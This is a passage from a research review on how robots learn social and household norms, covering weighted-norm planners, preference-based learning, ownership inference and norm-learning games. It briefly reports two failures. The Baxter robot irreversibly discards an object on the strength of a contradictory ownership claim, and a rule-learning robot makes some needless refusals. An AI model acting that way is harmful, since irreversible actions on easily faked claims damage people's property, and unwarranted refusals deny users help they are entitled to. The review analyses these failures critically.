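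These choices look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With γ = 0.999, it would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

Because the weights are widely spaced, penalties for a dirty floor, the most trivial norm, can total at most 100 and so can't outweigh the 200 for damage to the robot. But a serious violation can still carry a small expected penalty if it is unlikely. Since 40,000 × 0.005 = 200, the robot would accept a risk of just under 0.5% of injuring someone to avoid damaging itself once. A designer who chose 40,000 to put people first might not expect this.

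The penalty also grows with the duration of a violation, so a minute of talking too loudly would count as many violations, while barging in on a patient might count as one. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that counting by duration is probably wrong for real moral norms and that other measures could replace it.

The planner's biggest practical problem is that its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, the robot has 2^20, or about a million, combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider alongside each action. A ward has far more than 20 norms, so the robot would have to work out which few are relevant before it starts planning. The planner also needs the probability of each action's possible results in advance.

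The designer sets the weights in this planner. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, tried to infer them from behavior. A simulated agent on a 3-by-3 grid had one norm to stay in a good cell and another to avoid a bad cell on the way there. If the weight on the second norm was less than about 1.82 times the weight on the first, the agent went straight through the bad cell. It made a short detour when the ratio was between 1.82 and 9.5, made a long detour between 9.5 and 14, and gave up on the good cell above 14.

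When both true weights were 0.5, the algorithm inferred 0.67 and 0.33, yet the resulting policy was identical to the one the true weights produce. Because different weights can lead to the same behavior, a robot can infer only a range for their ratio from what it observes. If it watches nurses wait a minute at the door out of courtesy, it learns that they will accept at least a minute's delay, but not whether they would accept ten.

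### Asking people to set the balance

A robot can narrow that range by asking about cases it hasn't seen. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) starts with demonstrations from several experts. It infers a separate reward function for each expert using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to rewards that would explain it. A designer can add another reward for the task.

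The system then looks for weights w to combine these rewards. It shows a person two of the robot's runs, τ₁ and τ₂, and asks which is better. It assumes that

P(τ₁ preferred | w) = exp(w·r(τ₁)) / [exp(w·r(τ₁)) + exp(w·r(τ₂))]

where r(τ) lists the run's score on each reward function and w·r(τ) is the weighted total. After each answer, the system updates the probability of every set of weights, trains the robot on the average weights and asks again. It chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights.

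Suppose run A delivers three packages and helps one person, while run B delivers one and helps three. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the person weighting delivery at 0.8 and helping at 0.2, and 50% to the reverse. Someone with the first weights would score A at 2.6 and B at 1.4, and would choose B 23% of the time, compared with 77% for someone with the reversed weights. If the person chooses B, the probability of the reversed weights rises from 50% to 77%, and a second such answer raises it to 92%.

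In one test, a simulated agent had 75 steps in which it could fight a fire or escort six lost people to safety. After 25 questions, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps on the fire. An agent that learned one reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps on the fire. However, the MORAL agent also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, which the other agent lacked, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the rewards separate.

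A program gave all the answers in these tests. It always preferred the run that saved more people and considered the fire only to break ties. MORAL's weighted sum came close to reproducing this strict ranking. People would answer less consistently. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers in another test with random ones, the robot's behavior matched the intended balance much less closely.

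In the other test, an agent delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles in a room with breakable vases. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The researchers then trained an agent on the rewards learned from these demonstrations, and their feedback always favored the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because neither reward encouraged breaking them. But when the researchers added a delivery reward that ignored vases, giving it more weight led to more breakages. A norm that every nurse demonstrates might therefore hold despite some bad feedback, but still be overridden by a reward for speed that ignores it.

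### Obligations from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little's agent watches demonstrations and applies three rules instead of using weights. If everyone who reaches a state takes the same action there, that action is obligatory. If they take different actions, each of those is permitted. Any action that nobody takes is forbidden.

In a simulated supermarket, the agent had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had a single obligatory action for 278 (80%) of the 349 positions that were accessible and not already at the goal, which left it little to learn. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner, which lost 50 points per violation, took about 1,500 rounds to do so reliably. On a full shopping trip, the constrained agent committed no violations, such as bumping into other shoppers, while an ordinary learner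 could commit more than 50 per round early in training.

The head start was large, though, because the demonstrations came from another reinforcement learner that had already trained on the task, with penalties, for 2,500 rounds. The violations happened during the demonstrator's training instead. The method is still useful if human demonstrators already know the rules.

Most of the 278 "obligations" were also just directions to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the agent classifies as obligatory may only be the best one, and a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient. If every nurse turned left at the linen cupboard because that way was quicker, the agent would classify turning right as forbidden.

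A second algorithm looks for what changed between the places that all demonstrators visited. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, but taking a basket may only be convenient.

The agent also assumes that its actions always succeed, and it can't choose an action in a state that no demonstrator has reached. As with STAR's filter, the robot would stay outside if Ms. Jones had collapsed, unless a nurse had demonstrated going in without an answer. The obligations aren't assigned strengths, so an emergency can't outweigh them.

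### Does a single reward hide the norms?

All these researchers are wary of putting everything into one reward. Malle and colleagues object that a single reward does not distinguish what one person likes from what a community demands.

In a fixed environment, the choice between a weighted sum and a strict ranking may not affect the robot's behavior. *NormGym* (2026) gives its agents 10 points per goal and takes away 20 for a violation, which cancels out the points from both goals in an episode. A reward-maximising agent has no reason to break the norm if it can reach the same goals by another route. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained an agent on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but broke a norm. A weighted sum and a strict ranking led to the same policy.

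The objection is stronger when circumstances change. Suppose a robot has learned a 5-point penalty for entering room 12 in the afternoon. Perhaps Ms. Jones likes to nap then, or perhaps the ward closes the room for infection control. If she calls out, "Come in, I don't mind", she can waive her own preference but not the ward's rule. If she goes home, only the rule still applies. The robot can't tell from the penalty alone whether it reflects her preference or the ward's rule.

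A defender of rewards can reply that the state should record who is in the room and whether she has agreed, so that the reward can depend on those facts. The same reply works against Kasenberg and Scheutz's argument that ordinary rewards can't express norms that depend on history, since their own planner adds the necessary history to the state and then applies a simple penalty at each step. So the problem comes more from leaving out the facts that give the numbers their meaning than from using numbers, and a designer has to know which facts those are.

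Explanations are a harder problem for a robot that has only a reward function. Scheutz and Little point out that such a robot has no norm to cite when someone asks why it acted as it did. Knoks and Slavkovik add that a reason doesn't disappear when a stronger one outweighs it. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a child still owes the friend an apology. A robot that enters uninvited with urgent medication should also apologise to Ms. Jones, and it can do so only if it has kept track of which norm it broke.

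MORAL goes some way towards this by using several separate rewards, though it has one per expert rather than one per norm. The norm base of Malle and colleagues goes further, because it keeps the individual norms on record and the robot adds up the costs only to make its choice.

Their proposal, however, treats efficiency as a norm, which is accurate if the nurses demand prompt deliveries of each other and of the robot. If only a manager wants them, efficiency is a preference, and the robot would wrongly weigh it as a norm against the ward's privacy rules. The definition of a norm already includes the community that demands it, so the robot should store that community along with the 0.3.

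## How does a robot learn the rules of one household from its users?

A robot can learn from a crowd survey that people shouldn't throw away other people's belongings, but only the people who live in a home know whose mug is by the sink or which door has to stay shut. A stranger might never guess some of their rules. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports on families who tried out a robot at home. One parent put it into privacy mode during the day because he worked from home with sensitive client information.

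Current AI models can often follow such rules once somebody states them. In *LUDIUS* (2026), 56 of 57 runs that succeeded under a household's rules also succeeded when the researchers reversed the rules. But people often notice a rule only when the robot is about to break it, and a quick correction can be ambiguous. In an example from *CRAFT* (2026), a robot has two places to put down a glass of water. One is next to a laptop and close to the edge of the table, and the other is in the empty middle. If the user rejects the spot by the laptop, the rule could be to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. Once someone moves the laptop, the robot can't determine whether the rejection still applies.

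### Owners, permissions and rules

If a robot picks up a mug and someone calls out "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick up this mug, and that the reason is Casey's ownership. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that stores each of these separately:

- a graph that links every object to its possible owners, with a probability on each link;
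- a list of permissions for particular objects, such as "don't throw away this wallet";
- general rules, such as "don't throw away anything that somebody owns".

An object's ownership probabilities can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together. The list of permissions also allows for exceptions. For example, a robot may be allowed to handle all of Blake's things except Blake's favourite pencil.

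The robot combines the graph with the rules before it acts. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing away owned things applies with a value of 0.75. The robot does not throw the wallet away if this value is above a threshold set by the user. The value measures the robot's confidence that the rule applies, not how strong the rule is, so a single threshold would require the same confidence to rule out throwing the wallet away as to rule out moving it a few centimetres. A better robot would need to be much more certain before it did something it could not undo.

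### Learning a rule from an order or from examples

Suppose Anna stops the robot from throwing away her red mug. The learning algorithm starts with the broadest possible rule, "never throw anything away", and adds conditions so that the rule still covers the mug but covers as few as possible of the things people have allowed the robot to throw away. If Ben has already let the robot discard a red paper cup that nobody owned, "don't throw away things that somebody owns" is a better candidate than "don't throw away red things", which would also cover the cup.

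When a later permission contradicts a rule, the algorithm adds an exception to the rule. If Anna lets the robot discard one of her old newspapers, the algorithm looks for a condition that describes the newspaper but not the protected objects, and exempts anything that meets it from the rule.

The robot therefore needs users to tell it what it may do as well as what it may not. If they have never allowed it to throw anything away, nothing prompts the search to add a condition, and the robot could end up refusing to throw away anything.

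People can also state a rule directly. Tan and colleagues assume that a speaker may leave out details but rarely means something broader than the words. "Don't touch my stuff!" might mean "don't touch it while I'm using it", but almost never "don't touch anyone's stuff". So the system checks a stated rule against earlier examples and may narrow it, but doesn't extend it to other people.

### From owners to rules and back

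A robot that knows a rule can also use an order to work out who owns something. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot knows only the rule against throwing away owned things. It gives Anna a 0.3 chance of owning a chipped bowl and Ben a 0.2 chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the robot expects an objection with the same probability. If someone then tells it not to throw the bowl away, Anna's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68 and Ben's to 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45. If the robot already had a rule against throwing away anything red, and the bowl was red, it would learn nothing about the owner from the order, and neither probability would change.

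This inference can reach a conclusion from too little evidence. If Anna were the only person the robot knew about, one order would raise her probability from 0.3 to 1, because the formula includes only the rules the robot already has as possible reasons for the order. But she may have stopped the robot only because the bowl still had soup in it.

The starting probabilities of ownership come from people's claims and from a classifier the system trains for each person. The classifier uses the position and color of objects and when people last handled them, so it can infer that things near Anna's other things are probably hers. The system doesn't train it on owners inferred from rules, since that would treat the system's own guesses as new evidence.

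An unexpected order could mean that the robot is wrong about who owns something or that it has the wrong rules. Tan and colleagues use a simple heuristic to decide between the two. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot learns new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

### The robot that refused, and then gave in

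The researchers demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Zhi-Xuan Tan asked it to clear the workspace. When it tried to throw away a red object, Tan said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter stopped, correctly inferred that the other red objects were Tan's too, and finished the task without touching them.

Then Jake Brawer asked Baxter to throw away the object it had just spared. Baxter refused and apologised. But when Brawer claimed to be the object's only owner, Baxter threw it away.

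The refusal is impressive because nobody had told Baxter how to treat requests from a second person. But the ending shows how easily someone could exploit such a robot. Baxter had two contradictory claims to the object and acted on the later one, even though it could not undo throwing the object away. At home, a child could get rid of a sibling's toy by saying "that's mine". Asking Tan first would have prevented the loss.

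### How accurate was it?

The measured results come from a simulation with 20 colored blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. The robot had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, pick up one particular person's blocks, or collect red ones. The table shows how accurately the learned rules predicted what was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

| Blocks with permissions given | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
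|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 76.1% |

(The paper's text gives the middle condition as 75% of the blocks, but its results table gives it as 50%.)

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%, so permissions for just five blocks helped considerably. The rules were still unreliable. Their F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well they picked out the forbidden actions, was only about 0.52. Many different rules fit so few examples, and the robot often chose rules that differed from the true ones.

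In another test, the robot learned the true owners of half the blocks and guessed the rest with about 90% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a robot that assumed nobody owned anything would get 75% if the figure counts every pairing of a person with a block.

In the most realistic test, the robot cleared the blocks while a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. When it had to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that threw away every block. When it had to collect the blocks, it also averaged 6.3 mistakes, but a robot that ignored the rules made only 8.75. Some of the learning robot's mistakes were needless refusals.

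The teacher in this test never missed anything, and the robot treated every uncorrected action as correct. In a real home, an action may go uncorrected because nobody was in the room to see it.

### Watching, guessing and asking

A robot could also learn who owns what by watching. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, describe a robot that records who drinks from, picks up or uses each object. It gives more weight to repeated use than to someone standing nearby, and it can conclude that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. In a test on synthetic data for one day in an office, it answered every question about ownership correctly, compared with 33% without its record of who had used what. A language model wrote the day's events and people corrected the implausible ones, so the data was probably tidier than a real day.

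Watching who uses an object is a less reliable way to learn who owns it when people borrow things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, simulated a family of three with 34 objects, some of them borrowed or shared. Their robot used the language model GPT-4o to estimate each object's owner from the family's roles and a week of activity, and asked when it was unsure.

| Method | Objects with exactly the right owners |
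|---|---|
| Assume the last user is the owner | 58.8% |
| Assume the most frequent user is the owner | 64.7% |
| Language model without questions | 57.4% |
| Language model with questions | 98.8% |

Without asking questions, the language model did worse than picking the most frequent user, although a newer model might do better. When it could ask questions, it was almost perfect, but it needed about 28 for 34 objects. If each question was about a different object, the answers alone would account for about 84% of the objects, and the robot's high score would come mainly from asking the family about most of them.

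The robot also can't work out what it may do with an object just from knowing who owns it. In one home anyone may use any mug, while in another only Dad may use his. The robot has to learn such rules from the family, who have to tolerate teaching it.

### Questions during the washing-up

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this teaching less tedious. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, and the robot asks about objects as the user handles them. A language model gives each missing fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for how relevant it is to what the user is doing and one for how useful it would be for later tasks. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result. If Anna is drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" could score 2 × 2 = 4, while a question unrelated to drinking would score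 0 and be left for later.

Much of what the system learns is preference rather than norm. For example, Anna prefers to drink coffee from her blue cup, but nobody requires her to. The system can also ask whether others may use the cup, and the answer could be a norm that prohibits it.

Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tried three ways of teaching in a laboratory arranged like a home. In each round they tidied away five objects. They decided for themselves what to tell the robot, answered its questions afterwards, or answered them while tidying. Their ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more of a burden:

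| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to wonder what to teach it, but their overall workload hardly changed. When it asked during the task, they also didn't have to remember later why they had put something somewhere. Asking during the task probably interrupted them more, but the evidence is weak because the overall test across the three conditions was not significant. Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach.

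The interviews are more useful to a designer than the ranking. One participant had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another wanted to pause the questions when busy. A third complained that when the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it", they couldn't tell what it had remembered. If the robot read the stored rule back ("I won't let guests use this cup"), the user could catch a misunderstanding before the robot acted on it.

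Hu and colleagues showed that people can tolerate the robot's questions for one session. They didn't measure whether the robot had learned the right things, so the study doesn't show that the answers make it a better assistant.

### Learning what "quiet" means

A family and a robot's designer may agree that the robot should speak quietly in the evening but disagree about how quiet that is. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) built SONAR, a control system for social robots that addresses this problem with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a distance of 2 metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and as "medium" to a degree of 0.2.

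The robot starts with rules such as "in situations involving duty, speak at a low volume", and learns what "low" means from the people around it:

1. It records the volume, distance and amount of movement it observes, and classifies the situation.
2. Once it has enough observations of one kind of situation, it stretches its scale to include the highest and lowest values.
3. It moves the centre of "low" to the average it has observed.
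4. It adjusts the width of "low" to match the spread of the observations.

If ten relevant conversations averaged 35 decibels with a standard deviation of 5, the robot would aim to treat roughly 32.5 to 37.5 decibels as fully "low".

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this in two simulated societies with 1,000 observations per run. The observations cycled through eight kinds of situation, so the robot made its first adjustment after 73 observations if it waited for ten of one kind, or after 313 if it waited for forty. After that, its errors quickly fell to a low level, even when it misjudged the situation 20% of the time.

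The two societies had the same rules and speaking volumes, and differed only in how much people moved and how far apart they stood. "High" distance averaged 2.5 metres in one and 3 metres in the other. The robot adjusted the meaning of words in rules it already had, but it could not have discovered a new rule, such as silence after nine o'clock. It also learned from what people commonly do, so in a household where everyone shouts, it would learn to shout even if everyone wished the others would stop.

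People never tested the adaptive version of SONAR. In a separate study, 25 adults talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot, once when it ran as a plain chatbot and once when it followed SONAR's norms. The researchers switched adaptation off because a single session would not provide enough data. The norms were written for the study's five tasks, which included greeting the robot, telling it a secret and putting on a captain's hat to see whether the robot became more deferential.

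With the norms, the robot behaved as expected in 77% of cases on average. It also became deferential at the wrong moment 11 times, in some cases because it had seen the hat before anyone put it on. Participants found the SONAR version more considerate, appropriate and enjoyable. The abstract also reports higher trust, but the results show no significant difference in perceived trust. Since the SONAR version also asked more questions and moved more expressively, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from following norms.

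### "That's private" comes too late

Learning from mistakes is most troublesome when the mistake reveals private information. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that robots should learn each user's privacy norms from three kinds of feedback. Users can give an instruction ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), correct the robot afterwards ("That's private"), or hint at a boundary by lowering their voice or turning the robot away. The paper is a position paper with no experiment.

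In their proposal, the robot maximises

R_task − λ × C_privacy(s, I, a)

where R_task is the reward for progress on its task, C_privacy is the privacy cost and λ is how much this user cares about privacy compared with getting help. The cost depends on the situation s, the robot's action a and the inference I that it has drawn. The inference matters because a robot could see a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and conclude that someone has diabetes although nobody told it.

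A correction such as "That's private" is very informative to a household robot. It marks one inference and one action as strongly unwelcome in a particular situation, and it shows that the user cares enough to object. Instructions given beforehand require the user to foresee the problem, and most people can't list all their boundaries. Hints such as a lowered voice come more often, but they are ambiguous, because people also lower their voices when a baby is asleep.

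But if the robot mentions Anna's diabetes in front of a guest, her correction comes too late to keep it private. Asking first doesn't always help either, since "May I tell your guest about your diabetes?" also reveals it if the guest is listening. The robot would have to ask Anna alone, or begin with a strict rule against discussing anyone's health in front of others and let her relax it.

It is also unclear how broadly the correction applies, because Anna may be objecting to the topic, the guest, or the robot's having drawn the conclusion at all. If the robot never mentions a conclusion, she won't know to correct it. A log of the robot's inferences would help her find such conclusions, but it would also be another sensitive document in the house.

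### Few corrections, tired teachers and divided households

Each household provides little evidence, but the robot can make better use of it by asking a question that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. After the user rejects the glass of water, the robot could ask, "Is it the laptop or the edge?" and learn in a few seconds what might otherwise take several more rejections. It could also ask only when a wrong guess would do lasting damage.

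Nobody knows how long people will keep answering a robot's questions. Pepper's three questions per room took about ten seconds, but a home has far more objects than rooms. EgoAsk allowed up to three questions per object, so a household with 200 objects could face 600 questions. Hu and colleagues' participants each taught for one session, and there is no evidence that a family would still be patient in the third month.

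*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study, with no results yet, that may give a better idea of how teachers fare over time. People who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists and relatives, will teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a realistic test home, without live feedback from a robotics expert. Some will begin with a training visit. All will then get automated feedback on their teaching, and on the last visit they will invent their own tasks. They will be teaching physical skills by demonstration rather than teaching norms, but one measure is still relevant to norm learning. This is the gap between how well teachers think the robot will perform and how well it does, which matters because a carer who overestimates what the robot has learned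 may stop correcting it too soon.

More patience won't help if the members of a household want different things. Some differences are easy to represent. For example, Tan and colleagues' system can learn that the robot must not pick up one person's belongings but may pick up everyone else's. Others are conflicts, like the one Zhang and colleagues describe between a parent who wants the robot to monitor a room and a teenager who wants privacy there.

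Tan and colleagues' robot would handle such a conflict badly because its list of permissions records the action and the object but not who gave the order. Suppose Anna tells it to leave the old magazines alone and Ben tells it to throw them out. The robot would look for a feature of the magazines that explains the difference, such as their color or location, and might learn a rule that neither person intended. If it stored a name with each order, it could detect the disagreement and leave the magazines where they are until Anna and Ben have talked.

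## What can a game or a simulated world teach that a survey cannot?

A robot that learns in a home or on a ward makes mistakes that affect real belongings and patients. In a game, it can make many of those mistakes first without harming anyone. A game can also reveal prohibitions that a survey would miss because nobody thought to ask about them. For example, if the robot proposes leaving painkillers on a visitor's chair, the person playing with it will object.

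### The Norm Learning Game

Malle and colleagues designed the Norm Learning Game to improve the robot's starting norm base. The players are people from the community where the robot will work. A round of the simplest version, played in text, goes like this:

1. The teacher sets the context ("You are at the front desk") and assigns a task, such as delivering Ms. Jones' medication to her room.
2. The robot looks up the norms for the contexts it expects to pass through and proposes a sequence of actions.
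3. The teacher corrects the plan by introducing a new variant of a context, adding a norm or changing a norm's strength.
4. The robot updates its norm base.

The teacher states the robot's starting point, so the robot does not have to recognise it. The robot has a fixed list of actions, and the teacher adds a norm by picking one of them.

Suppose the robot proposes to fetch a painkiller, walk to the room, go in because the door is open, put the medication by the bed without a word and leave. This plan contains all three errors that the game is meant to expose:

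| Error | In this plan | Correction | Change to the norm base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | The robot keeps silent, as if it were simply in a patient's room | The teacher names the context, "delivering medication", and perhaps the features that identify it | A new row for this variant of "patient's room" |
| Missing norm | It picks up the painkiller without asking | The teacher adds "ask for the chief physician's permission" | A value in a cell that was empty |
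| Wrong strength | It puts entering through the open door ahead of announcing itself | The teacher says that announcing matters more, or calls it "required" | New strengths, with both actions kept in the row |

When a teacher corrects the strength of a norm, the robot may learn only which of two norms is stronger. If entering has a strength of +0.5 and announcing has +0.3, and the teacher says that announcing matters more, any value above +0.5 for announcing would fit the remark. A word such as "required" is more precise, and would put announcing at about +0.94 on the illustrative scale in the second section.

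Changing a norm's strength may also be the wrong fix, because the robot should do both things: announce itself and then enter. Even if announcing had the highest possible strength, the robot could walk in, announce itself at the bedside and break neither norm as written. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that giving one action priority often means "do X before Y". They suggest expressing this in linear temporal logic, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner already uses.

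In the text version, the fixed types of feedback also prevent ambiguity, because the teacher has to choose which kind of error to correct. On its own, "Don't go in yet!" could mean that a doctor is examining Ms. Jones, that the robot has to knock, or that it gives too much weight to speed. Once teachers can speak freely, the robot will have to infer which one they mean or ask.

Since no patient is waiting in a simulation, the robot can also compare the corrections from all its teachers and ask about contradictions. If the nurses disagreed about knocking when a patient is asleep, the robot could ask them why and might find that half were thinking of medication that can wait until morning.

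The game tests only the parts of the norm base that the robot's plans reach. This saves work, because a ten-step plan checks perhaps ten of the 38,400 cells in the first section's example, and those are cells the robot would use. But it could leave emergencies untested. The robot will learn what to do when Ms. Jones has collapsed behind the door only if a teacher thinks to set up that round.

### The virtual reality version and the missing test

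Text leaves out much of what people use to recognise a context, such as who is standing where. Malle and colleagues were therefore also developing a virtual reality version in the game engine Unity. People wearing headsets would at first watch a simulated robot act in hospital hallways and patient rooms. They could look around freely and notice small changes in the situation.

The designers could reuse the text version's norm base and list of actions. Teachers would give feedback in ordinary speech, and the robot would have to recognise the context from the virtual scene. In later versions it would also learn new actions, for example by combining familiar ones. The researchers would deploy a physical robot only after it had proved reliable in such tests.

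In 2020 they wrote that a full test was "yet to come". No full test seems to have followed, although members of the group tested parts of the idea in the teaching studies described earlier. Chi and Malle had people teach a virtual robot, but the experimenters controlled its progress. The robot in Hsiung and colleagues' study did learn from feedback, but programs taught it instead of people.

People are willing to teach, and an algorithm can learn, but there is no good evidence yet that a norm base improves when the two play together. A convincing test would have people from the same community who had not played judge plans the robot made before and after the game, without knowing which were which.

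### Learning norms on the side

An earlier proposal, entered in the EthicsNet Guardians' Challenge, would have AI systems learn norms while doing useful work. The contest was about how to build a dataset for training AI to behave ethically, much as ImageNet had provided pictures for training AI to recognise objects. The entry argued that a fixed dataset was the wrong approach and that an AI needs situations where it can act and receive feedback.

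The argument is based on how people learn. Children learn what to do in particular situations long before they form general principles. They also learn simple rules, such as always holding hands when crossing the street, before they learn the exceptions. The entry draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of how moral reasoning develops in people, and assumes that AI systems will develop similarly.

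In the proposed design, the AI does a job people already want done, such as working as a personal assistant like Siri or Alexa. It watches its users, asks them about norms and gets feedback on its actions. It also gives cues about how advanced it is, so that people know whether to correct it as they would a child or an adult. Developers would have to find suitable cues by experiment and persuade AI companies to build the system into their products. The design also needs an AI that is motivated to look for norms, but the entry does not explain how to build one.

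Collecting feedback during everyday use could help with the teacher fatigue described in the last section, because people who use an assistant every day have their own reasons for correcting it. But the assistant's mistakes would affect real people, unlike mistakes in the Norm Learning Game. The feedback would also consist of likes and dislikes, which mix personal preferences with norms. The entry recommends using teachers from several cultures, even though they will contradict each other.

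The entry's claim that an AI has to learn by acting is weaker. It argues this because all agents known to learn norms do so by acting, but AI systems may not need to learn as people and animals do. The entry also cites a study in which three-year-olds inferred a norm from seeing a single action. A robot that did the same could mistake a nurse's habit for a rule.

### A comic strip as the judge

In 2019, Frazier and colleagues trained a program on text alone, using *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The program classified descriptions of behavior from the comic as normative or not with up to 90% accuracy, and descriptions from two other collections of text with 83% and 85%. This is some evidence against the EthicsNet argument, though recognizing good behavior in a written description is easier than behaving well.

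Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, then used this classifier to train agents in three small text worlds:

- In the playground world, the agent has to put on sports gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play. On the way it can help or interrupt its teammates.
- In the superhero world, it has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than doing the informant a favor and persuading the robber to surrender.
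- In the post office, it earns points for stamping forms. Each time it helps somebody, it loses the chance to earn points for one form.

The researchers combined the task reward with the classifier's output in two main ways. The first, which they tried in two versions, multiplied the reward for an action by a norm score. The second, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and multiplied the agent's preference for each possible action by a norm score just before the agent chose one.

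| World | Task reward only | Reward × norm score | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Learned that optional actions were unnecessary | About 40% "normative" actions in one version | About 40% "normative" actions |
| Superhero | Favored the violent route | Almost always took the peaceful route | Took the peaceful route more often than not |
| Post office | Did not help | Hardly ever helped | Helped far more, but earned only about 40% of the best task score |

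The post office result shows why multiplying the task reward by a norm score is a poor way to teach helpfulness. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the norm score. The method worked in the superhero world because both routes led to a reward, and the norm score could favor one of them.

Policy shaping doesn't have this problem, but its formula, as printed, could make a good action less likely. The agent's preferences can be negative, and multiplying a negative preference by a high norm score makes it more negative.

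The 40% figures for the playground are also doubtful, because any action off the shortest route counted as normative unless it made the agent fail. Taken literally, that rule counts interrupting a teammate as normative.

Nobody rated the agents' behavior, although the abstract describes it as "perceived as being more normative". The 50 Mechanical Turk participants only wrote the descriptions of actions that the classifier judged, three for each action. With two sets of descriptions, an agent in the superhero world strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier misjudged some actions and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones. A ward robot that relied on such a classifier might behave differently depending on whether its software described an action as "checking on" a patient or "walking in on" one. Al Nahian and colleagues warn against using models trained this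 way in the real world.

Later researchers have changed what the judge measures. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) weighted an agent's rewards using both written and unwritten norms, and they argue from their tests that the two work better together than separately. In *Patronus*, Sagar replaced the single moral score with five dimensions, including care and fairness. But *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Al Nahian's method and others like it still need something to judge the agent's behavior. People have to supply the standard for judging how an agent behaves in the situations a simulated world provides.

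### Watching what people do in a simulated room

Researchers often study reactions to robots with vignettes, which are short descriptions or videos of a situation. In *Interactive Vignettes* (2021), Lee, Sakashita and colleagues proposed letting people move around inside the scene, get a response from the robot and influence what happens next.

One study recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 87 who completed the task. Each played tic-tac-toe in a simulated studio with a robot arm that a teammate in another city was supposedly controlling. In one version, the robot stayed where it was. In another, it moved half a metre towards or away from the board to show whose turn it was. In the third, it also followed the player's position and reacted to the result. People rated the teammate as warmer, more responsive and happier to be playing in the third version than in either of the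 others.

A video study could have collected most of those ratings. The new information came from the log, which recorded each player's moves, path and point of view. Most people stood to the left of the board, away from the robot on the right. Position data like this is useful for learning norms about personal space, because few people could say in a survey how many centimetres they want between themselves and a robot.

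The log doesn't record people's reasons, however. They may have wanted to keep their distance, or just to see the board. Lee and colleagues also warn that the lack of a physical robot could affect how people respond. Their experiment shows that researchers can collect such data cheaply, but without a video version or a real robot for comparison, it doesn't show that people would stand in the same place in a real studio.

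### Norms drawn from human play

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) put AI agents and people in the same game in real time. In the study, 96 adults played 3,456 short games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle at a crossing. Both started with 50 points and lost points for changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. A collision left the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

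The researchers compared the games with high combined scores to the rest and identified three principles:

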